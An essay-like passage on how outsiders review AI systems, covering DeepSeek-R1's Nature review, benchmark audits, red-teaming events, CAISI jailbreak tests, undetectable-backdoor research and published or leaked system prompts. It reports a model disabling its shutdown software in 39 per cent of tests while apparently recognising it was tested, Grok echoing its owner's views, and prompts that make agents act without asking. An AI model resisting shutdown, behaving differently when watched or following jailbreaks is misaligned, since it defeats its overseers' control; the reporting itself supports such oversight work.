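This kind of secrecy has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers notice before publishing, and Calif held back its PHP findings while the project prepared a fix. Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure when a flaw affects systems in use, but distinguishes it from slowing the research itself. She shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies' statement cites her in support of its position but gives no date for publishing the methods. Without the methods, independent cryptographers cannot confirm the result or look for related weaknesses.

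Within days, the restrictions covered tools as well as findings. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay dated 8 December, the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) reports that Anthropic now forbids all customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects its new safeguards to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block some legitimate work. Grubbs fears that independent research will decline while government agencies and AI companies continue theirs in private. He may be overstating the danger, since researchers can still use other models, including ones they run themselves. But if the best reviewers are now hosted AI models, the companies that run them can decide what outsiders are able to review.

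### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

The competitions for AES and the post-quantum standards worked well partly because everyone attacked a fixed target. The specifications were public, and a team that found a weakness knew its rivals were studying the same design. Downloaded model weights are also fixed, but a provider can change a hosted model.

Cryptographers also make exact claims. HAWK's designers had stated how much work an attacker would need to do, so nobody could dispute that an attack needing much less work showed a failure. PHP's developers gave no such figure, but everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to run code on a server. AI developers more often say that a model is safe or helpful, and a single bad answer does not refute a claim that bad answers are rare. They could make more precise claims about narrow behaviours. Tarn, the invented company with the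 tenants' chatbot, could have promised that at least 95 per cent of answers to a published set of questions would include the legal deadline. The lawyer who asked those questions and found the deadline missing from 60 of 200 answers would then have shown that Tarn had broken its promise.

A successful cryptographic attack can be very easy to check. As Green notes, anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other result from July 2026, a faster attack on seven-round AES, is only a calculation on paper, because no computer could carry it out. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was right.

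Faults in AI models vary just as widely in how hard they are to confirm. If a model reproduces a private document from its training data, a reviewer can confirm it by comparing the two texts. To show that a model gives worse advice to tenants than to landlords, she needs hundreds of answers and people qualified to mark them. Green also warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real than real ones, so they may produce fault reports faster than anyone can check them.

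People who attack ciphers have good reasons to look for flaws. Competing designers want to eliminate rival designs, academics build careers on famous breaks, and Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE. Hardly anyone had a comparable reason to read the code of OpenSSL or xz Utils. Some AI developers now pay for reports of faults, and breaking a famous chatbot's safeguards attracts attention, but someone who finds a dull but harmful error in a little-known system can't expect money or fame.

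Even if all these conditions held, a model's weights would be much harder to review than source code. Programmers write code for other programmers to read, and a reviewer can point to the line where OpenSSL should have checked a length. Reviewers can't do this with weights, because no single number among the billions corresponds to a rule such as "leave out the deadline". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but they mostly have to run it and watch what it does, so they find only the faults that their questions happen to trigger. Freund could follow a half-second delay back to the code that caused it, but someone who notices a strange answer from a model often cannot find the cause.

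A deliberate backdoor could be even harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor that no one could feasibly detect by testing the model's answers. For certain simple kinds of model, they proved that even a reviewer with the weights and the training data could not detect one.

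## What outside reviewers have found in published AI models and tests

In September 2025, Nature published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, probably the first major language model to go through a journal's peer review. Nature posted the referees' reports, and anyone could download the model's weights, so readers can compare what the invited referees learned from reading the paper with what other people learned from running the model.

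### DeepSeek-R1 at Nature

R1 writes out long working before it answers a question. DeepSeek made R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to its base model, V3-Base, which had mainly learned to continue text. The model attempted a maths or coding problem several times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely.

DeepSeek submitted the paper in February 2025, a few weeks after releasing R1, and Nature sent it to eight referees. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the authors responded to the reports by toning down language that made the model sound human and adding detail about its safety and the kinds of data used to train it. Nature's editorial on the paper, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), adds that the referees noticed the draft had little information about safety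 tests, so the authors wrote a section comparing R1 with its rivals. They also described how they had tried to avoid contamination. The supplementary material disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

All of these changes were to the paper. By the time it appeared, people had downloaded the R1 model 10.9 million times. A referee who thought the model dangerous could have delayed publication but not recalled the weights.

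The referees also could not establish what data R1 was trained on. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, though the base model's web data would have included some AI-written text, but it did not release the data. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, said he could not be 100 per cent sure that R1 had not copied such examples. But he was fairly satisfied, because other laboratories had got good results from the same method without copying.

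Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, doubted that R1's written working shows how it reaches an answer. He explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training rewarded every word of an attempt that ended in the right answer, including the dead ends, so it did not encourage the model to write down the steps that mattered. He also warned that R1 might have memorised some benchmark answers.

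Nature's editors argued that independent review would curb hype in an industry where companies assess their own work. A later commentary in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence complained that the review of one paper about an AI model had been too lenient. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* explains that the reviewed paper's main text covered the training data in a single sentence, and that its 83 pages of supplementary material gave the number of maths problems but not their source. The reviewed paper also did not discuss who is responsible if the model produces something harmful.

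The commentary's complaint that DeepSeek's safety tests were all static is less convincing. DeepSeek did try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, although a prepared list of them is an easier test than a person who keeps adapting. The critic is right about the data. The referees got DeepSeek to say more about it, but no one outside the company had seen the data when Nature published the paper.

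### What strangers learned by running the weights

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one of DeepSeek's claims about R1-Zero six months before the Nature paper appeared. DeepSeek had reported that during training R1-Zero began to write "wait" and "aha" and to recheck its work, as if it had learned on its own to reflect. Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base, the model before that training, on 500 maths problems and found that it already did this. R1-Zero did it more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

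They also found a bias in the training formula. For each problem, DeepSeek's method sampled a group of answers and gave answer *i* an "advantage":

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so right answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative one. The formula then divided the advantage by the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 would lose 0.01 per token if it were 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it were 1,000. Training therefore favoured long wrong answers over short wrong ones. This division may have caused at least part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed the two divisions, wrong answers stopped getting steadily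 longer and performance did not drop.

Other teams tried the method on different models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that accuracy improved in all ten base models it covers and answers grew longer in nine. Results like these are why Tunstall is confident that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI. But Liu and colleagues advise caution about replications that start from Alibaba's Qwen models, as many do. One Qwen maths model averaged 38.2 per cent when given only the questions and 23.8 per cent with the usual worked examples, which suggests that its earlier training included questions paired with answers.

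Thirteen days after the Nature paper, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a much harsher assessment of DeepSeek's safety. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for US models. DeepSeek's own paper had rated R1 slightly safer than two OpenAI models on standard tests. However, as Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports, the paper also called R1 "relatively unsafe" without its external safety mechanisms and found that jailbreaks made every model it tested much less safe.

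The configurations tested help reconcile the two assessments. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek's service applies. CAISI could only have reached closed models such as GPT-5 through a hosted service, and filters there may explain part of the gap. CAISI was also hardly neutral, since the Commerce Secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". But because DeepSeek's weights are public, sceptics can rerun at least the public tests.

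CAISI's later review of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how accurate scores can support a doubtful claim. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced the company's scores on two public benchmarks. Z.ai had also said that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

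### Reading the GPT-4 report without OpenAI's help

Reviewers have much less to examine when the developer releases only a document. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report and a "system card" describing its risks, but it did not release the weights and described the training data only in a few general phrases. Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024), in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, treated the report like a journal submission. They added line numbers and collected comments from 12 reviewers in six countries, who worked in fields including AI, law, public health and bioethics.

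The reviewers praised the system card and the effort behind the tests. Their criticisms were mostly about missing information. OpenAI had not said who rated the model's answers during training or what instructions the raters had, so outsiders could not judge whose values the ratings reflected. Nor had it named the third parties from which it licensed data. The model's answers gave users little indication of its confidence, which the reviewers thought especially risky in medicine. They also noted that early drafts of the report, still legible in its source files, contained much more about toxic content.

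These are sensible points, but a careful reader could have made almost all of them in the first week, and the review came out ten months after the launch. OpenAI also had no reason to reply, because it had not asked for a review and had nothing to gain from passing one. DeepSeek had to answer its referees to publish in Nature, so the journal served as a modest forum in Bovens's sense, which the GPT-4 reviewers lacked.

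### Errors in the tests themselves

Much of what outsiders believe about a model comes from benchmark scores, so a fault in a benchmark can mislead people about every model tested on it. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) describes BIG-bench, an early attempt to prevent such faults. Contributors proposed tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and others commented publicly on whether the answers were right and the tasks were new and hard enough. The benchmark had 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions. Anyone whose task was accepted became an author of the paper, an incentive that OpenSSL's unpaid reviewers lacked.

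Most benchmarks have had less scrutiny before release, and later audits have found many errors:

| Benchmark | Audit | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Gema and colleagues, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) | Errors in about 6.5% of questions, and in 57% of those on virology |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | FutureHouse, a research laboratory (2025) | Published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers |
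| SWE-bench, real programming problems | OpenAI (2024) | 68% of the sampled problems were too vague, had unfair tests or had other serious faults |
| τ-bench, customer-service tasks | Zhu and colleagues, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) | A program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks |

The faults make some scores too high and others too low. In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid. The correct outcome is then no change, so a program that does nothing passes. SWE-bench understated models' ability. OpenAI paid 93 programmers to check its problems and kept 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o's score roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 per cent.

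Even that check missed many faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems, out of the 500, that one of its later models had failed to solve consistently. It found serious faults in 59 per cent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that failed them but solved all the others would score about 84 per cent. To score much higher, it would have to guess details missing from the problem descriptions or remember the original programmers' fixes.

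Humanity's Last Exam had expert reviewers, but its organisers told them they need not verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The organisers later estimated the error rate in the disputed subjects at about 18 per cent. Even at that lower rate, a chemist who answered every question correctly would lose nearly a fifth of the marks.

Auditors could find these errors because the questions and answers were public. Nobody outside the US government can check the unpublished test on which GLM-5.2 did so badly. CAISI had a good reason to keep it secret, since a model cannot have memorised questions that nobody has posted, but readers have to trust that it contains fewer mistakes than the public tests did.

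### Public red-teaming events

The largest early attempt to involve the public in testing took place at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make models from eight companies misbehave, for instance by getting them to invent facts or reveal a hidden credit card number. They held 17,469 conversations, and judges accepted 2,702 of them, about 15 per cent, as successes.

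That percentage is a poor measure of how often the models fail in ordinary use, because everyone was trying to break them and each person had less than an hour. The event did show that people with no training in AI can find faults. Participants did not know which company's model they were testing, and the organisers' report did not compare the companies. The anonymity probably made it easier to get eight competitors to take part, but it also meant no single company had to answer for the results.

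An event in Singapore in late 2024 recruited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. About two-thirds of the successful attempts to find bias were in regional languages rather than English. The organisers had encouraged people to use those languages, so this doesn't prove that the models were worse in them. But testers who spoke only English would have missed all of those examples.

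Smaller groups with specialist knowledge may find more of the problems that matter. *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a session in which American election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to voters' questions. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate. For example, Nevada lets people register to vote on election day, but four of the five models gave a deadline weeks earlier. A programmer would probably have missed that error. Meta dismissed the findings because the testers had used its model through a developer interface rather than its public chatbot. The objection had some merit, although many companies build their own products on that interface.

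### Who does the reviewing

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the treatment of workers who label data. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was shrinking. Third parties were more thorough on bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups of users.

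Third parties cannot make up for everything that developers leave out. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes about nurses and engineers, but only the developer knows what it paid its data workers or where its training text came from. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell the product or the law requires them. Reuel and colleagues searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, so they probably undercounted what journalists and campaigners find.

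Reviewers are also concentrated in a few rich countries. For *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues searched for African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025 and found only twelve that met their criteria. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and model access it needed. African researchers often supplied the questions and language expertise, while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. Projects that didn't control their own resources were at most partly independent.

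The same division appeared in joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili for a 2025 exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. Twelve projects and three exercises are a small sample, and the published documents may leave out some work. Still, a team that writes the questions but cannot run them cannot repeat a test when the developer disputes the result or releases a new version.

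Few universities anywhere can afford the hardware that the largest models need, which limits how much open weights help. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work.

### Models that outsiders cannot examine

Liu and colleagues could test DeepSeek's claims about training because they had the weights from before and after it. Nobody outside the companies can do this for the most capable models, which are all hosted. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. More recent estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models vary with what is measured. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight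 model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Even a few months' lag matters because new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. The lag matters less for everyday faults, such as bad advice to tenants or voters, because many people use less capable models. Findings about an open-weight model may also apply to hosted rivals trained in similar ways, but companies disclose too little for anyone to be sure that the training is similar.

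Outsiders can question a hosted model through its provider's service. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, did this with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026, without money or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in 39 per cent of tests, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down when warned that a shutdown was imminent. This fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested and might behave differently in normal use. A reviewer with the model's weights could look for signs of that recognition inside the model and try to suppress them, but one using a hosted service can only write more realistic tests.

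Even that is impossible for models that a company keeps entirely to itself, such as the unreleased models behind the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

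## What published system prompts reveal and leave out

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, but some companies let them read its system prompt. Prompts are written in ordinary language, so a lawyer or a teacher can review one. A company can also change the prompt faster than any other part of the system. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour a product or a politician by tomorrow can add a sentence to the prompt, while retraining the model would take weeks.

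Few AI companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, as having published prompts for their leading chatbots as of November 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published none. Since August 2024, Anthropic has posted the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, along with later changes. These prompts don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude.

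### The case for publishing prompts and specifications

The best-known argument for publishing system prompts is *Make The Prompt Public*, which the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project wrote in response to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025. It argues that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a model, and that publishing it would let everyone see the attempt. It gives an earlier example from Google, whose Gemini image generator put Black and brown people into pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers because its prompt asked for a range of genders and ethnicities. The prompt also told the model not to reveal the guidelines. The forecasters worry more about manipulation that nobody would notice, such as a chatbot that gently steers people towards its owner's opinions or recommends an advertiser's antidepressant to a user who feels sad.

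A company could also train a bias into the model, which takes longer than editing the system prompt but leaves no sign of the bias there. Developers typically train a model on thousands of example questions and answers, which people and AI models write based on its behaviour specification. AI Futures Project thinks publishing or examining all of these examples is impractical, so it asks companies to publish the specification instead.

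According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less published their specifications already. Many examples in OpenAI's specification involve bomb-making, because the company wants its model to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb but still explain the history of the Manhattan Project. The forecasters found the specifications boring and took that as a good sign. Such detail also helps reviewers, because it is much easier to show that a model broke a specific rule than that it fell short of a general value such as honesty.

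A dishonest company could publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project replies that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in a biscuit, and mostly don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee told to train a model on a secret specification can report it. This is a good answer to a lie that many employees would have to know about, but a weaker one to an honest mistake or to a single employee who changes the live prompt without permission. xAI reported one of each in 2025.

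Full publication could also be dangerous. A specification might list the worst bomb-making techniques so that the model knows to avoid them. The forecasters would let a company redact such a passage if it explained what the passage covers and had outside experts confirm that it contained nothing else. Readers would then have to trust the experts, which seems reasonable for a page about bombs but less so if half the document is redacted.

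The post also urges governments to require publication, noting that a rule in any large market would probably change what companies do everywhere. Existing rules are more modest. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines two. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators the system prompt as part of the model's specification. In the United States, companies selling language models to the federal government may disclose the prompt as evidence that the model is politically neutral. Neither rule gives the public a right to read the prompt, and the European code does not require a log of changes.

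### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

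xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

Nobody outside xAI could read the prompt when the May incident happened. The wording that people later shared came from Grok's own output, and AI Futures Project warns that it may be fabricated. Some people suspected that the instruction had reached the model through a separate tool, in which case a published prompt would not have shown it. Someone who had evaded xAI's internal review would probably not have copied the new sentence to a public page, so publication could have exposed the change only if the public copy updated automatically.

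### The July posts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the public prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the new version instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It also instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. By the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was reporting complaints about the new instructions. So far, publication was working as its supporters had hoped, because people could see a politically loaded instruction, find out when it appeared and object to it.

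That same day, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about a stranger's surname. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. NPR linked the posts to that line, and so did Simon Willison, an independent researcher who tests new models and collects their prompts.

A few days later, xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July to code elsewhere in the system had added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was using on X, and the additions stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run experiments to find the harmful instructions, and it blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things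 engaging. Willison (2025) checked the history of the published prompts and found that they had never included the line about offending people.

xAI had an obvious motive to blame old code rather than a sentence it had just chosen to add, and outsiders could not repeat its experiments. But its account fits the timing, because the public line appeared on the Sunday and the worst posts came on the Tuesday, after the code update. xAI also put a similar line about politically incorrect claims into Grok 4, its next model, and into the revised prompts that The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted after the apology. No similar outburst seems to have followed. If xAI's account is right, people who read the published prompt found a suspicious sentence, drew a sensible conclusion and were wrong, because they had never seen the sentences that did the damage.

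The prompt may not have been the main cause of Grok's behavior. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the prompt would not turn other companies' models into Nazis, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. Czopek (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, also thought Grok's training had probably played a part. A sentence that is harmless in one company's prompt could therefore be disastrous in another's, and xAI had published very little about how it trained Grok.

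### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of all this. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, thought about a controversial subject before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he bought a month's subscription and asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, demanding a one-word answer. It searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". For another user, the model looked for earlier statements by Grok instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison with a table.

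Neither the system prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that the model was connecting two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company soon confirmed a similar explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to infer that it should align its answer with Musk or xAI.

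No one could have predicted this from the prompt. People discovered it by using the chatbot and reading the list of searches it displays with its answers. Publishing the prompt became more useful once people knew about the fault. xAI added a line saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone could read the new line, ask the question again and see whether it worked.

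The public history also records a fix that took two attempts. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI told it to avoid such searches, and later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction (Willison, 2025).

Corrections like these are among the most informative parts of a prompt, because a line forbidding an odd behaviour usually means the model has done it. In April 2026, Willison quoted an instruction from OpenAI's coding tool Codex never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. A reader can infer that the model had been mentioning such creatures when they weren't relevant, but not how often it did so or whether the instruction stopped it.

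### Whether xAI kept its prompts up to date

In July 2025, Willison complained that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended a system that would publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. There are also technical ways to prove which prompt a server is running. His concern about manual copying seems to have been justified. xAI's GitHub page shows no update to its collection of Grok prompts since 18 November 2025, although the company changed several of its other projects in August and September 2026. The collection still has 66 open issues and 27 open proposed edits from the public. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

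Someone who reads the repository today is probably studying an old version of the chatbot, and the date is the only sign of this. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged since that November, but that is hard to believe because the company changed them repeatedly within ten days in July 2025.

### An audit of 88 products

Few companies publish their prompts, so anyone who wants to compare them has to rely on leaks. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the prompts of 88 commercial products, including general chatbots, coding assistants and search tools, using six public collections of leaked or openly disclosed prompts. The audit covered instructions that protect users and "problematic" ones that work against them, under eight headings such as truthfulness, privacy and manipulation. It excluded instructions that a product needs just to function.

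The language model Claude Opus 4.6 first selected passages, casting a deliberately broad net. Six trained reviewers then removed weak candidates and added some that the model had missed. Three experts made the final decisions, and an instruction counted as problematic only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues report a total of 3,249 instructions, but their final dataset contains 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, some of which fall under several headings. The figure of 3,249 presumably includes candidates that the reviewers later rejected.

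Of the 2,420 labels, 2,346 were protective and 74 problematic. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had protective instructions under all eight headings. Problematic instructions appeared in 34 products, or 38.6 per cent. One told the model never to say that it was an AI language model. Another told it to work the user's personal information into its answers without explaining where it came from. The most common problem, found in 18.2 per cent of products, concerned users' control over the system. These instructions often told a coding assistant or other agent to carry out its plans without asking first.

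The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation. A company might defend that as friendliness, but it could harm a lonely user.

Prompts seem to be improving. The average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 by late 2025, though prompts also more than tripled in length. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67 per cent in early 2025 to 29 per cent at the end of the year.

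Counting instructions favours companies that write long prompts. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product, but a company that trained its model well might need fewer. Anthropic's own model also made the first selection, which is slightly awkward even though people made the final decisions.

A more basic limit of such an audit is that it can miss problems that don't come from any particular instruction. Lin and colleagues found six problematic instructions in the prompt for Grok 2 but none in the prompt for Grok 4, the model that looked up its owner's opinions. They may have used a copy from after xAI corrected the prompt, but they would probably have found none in the original either, because no line in it was at fault.

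The authenticity of the leaked texts is also uncertain. For 50 of the 88 products, Lin and colleagues found a prompt for the same product in another collection, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70 per cent. The copies may date from different months, or one may leave out the tool descriptions, so low overlap doesn't show that a text is fake. For Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt had about 102,000 characters in one collection and 237,000 in another. The other 38 prompts each came from a single collection, so readers have to trust its maintainers that the text is authentic. The sample is also more likely to include products whose prompts leak easily. The audit is therefore decent evidence that some companies give their models instructions that work against users, but 38.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

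### Published and leaked versions of the same prompt

Researchers can use Anthropic's archive to compare published prompts with leaked ones. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) matched five published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models and measured how many of the five-word sequences in each published prompt appear word for word in the leaked one.

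| Model | Published, words | Leaked, words | Published wording found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Patsakis and colleagues sorted the text by subject with a simple program that looks for words typical of each subject. By the program's count, safety policy made up 34.5 per cent of the published prompts and 8.9 per cent of the leaked ones, while instructions about tools and procedures made up 17.1 per cent of the published prompts and 57.2 per cent of the leaked ones.

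The leaked prompts contain more words about safety than the published ones, about 1,800 compared with about 1,060. Safety makes up a smaller share of a leaked prompt, 8.9 per cent, because the leaked versions also contain about 11,000 more words about tools. The difference in percentages therefore does not show that Anthropic padded the public version with talk of safety.

Much of this extra text is probably dull, such as how to format a search request. Some of it may matter to users, because instructions about tools can determine when a chatbot searches the web or whether it asks before changing a file. Many of the problematic instructions that Lin and colleagues found in other companies' prompts were tool instructions like these. According to the Future of Life Institute, Willison had already pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic was leaving out the tool descriptions. Still, someone who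 read only the published prompts would think that Claude's instructions were mostly about character and safety.

The comparison covers one company because no other developer in the collections had a similar archive. Nobody has confirmed that the leaked texts are genuine or complete. The high overlap for four of the models is some evidence that they are genuine, but a forger could have copied the published part, and the overlap is no evidence about the other 17,000 words. The overlap for Sonnet 4.6 is so low that the published and leaked texts may be different versions.

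Leaked prompts also change much more between versions than published ones do. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, each new version added or removed about 15,000 words on average, compared with about 1,300 in the published Sonnet series. Some of the apparent changes probably arise because not every leak captured the same amount of the prompt.

The sorting program was also crude. In a check of 48 passages, it put 35 in the right category, including only four out of six each for tools and safety. Patsakis and colleagues scored this check by keyword, without independent human judges. The difference in length does not depend on the program, so it is more reliable than the difference in content.

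### What a reader can infer without running the system

A prompt is good evidence of what its author wanted. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison after finding that they had written prompts to get round the ethical limits of a companion app. In the invented example of Tarn, the housing lawyer could have objected, from the prompt alone, to the instruction to favour settling with the landlord. But she could not have learned from the prompt that 60 of 200 answers would leave out the legal deadline, because no one had told the model to leave it out.

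A reader also can't assume that a model will follow an instruction. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about how well they work. Some papers report that clear rules reduce unsafe answers. Others report that models stop following rules in long conversations, or follow a user's instruction when the developer's should take priority. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but the model's behaviour does not. The American procurement rule seems open to this problem, because a company could write "be politically neutral" in its prompt and submit the sentence as evidence, whether or not it had any effect. Neumann and colleagues recommend treating disclosure as the start of an evaluation and testing the model's behaviour as well.

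Inferring anything from what a prompt does not contain is even riskier. Grok 4's searches came from the model's own reasoning, and the July posts apparently came from instructions outside the published text. A product may also have several layers of instructions written by different companies. In August 2025, Willison used GPT-5 through OpenAI's service for developers and found that it knew the date, though he had not supplied it. OpenAI was evidently adding hidden instructions. A company that builds a chatbot on such a model could publish all its own instructions without knowing the full prompt.

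Reading a system prompt is most useful for deciding what to test. If the model has open weights and its prompt is published, a reviewer who suspects a particular line can delete it, ask the same questions again and compare the answers. xAI ran similar experiments on Grok in July 2025, but outsiders could not have done so in time because they first learned of the lines xAI blamed from its apology.

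## Knowing which system was reviewed

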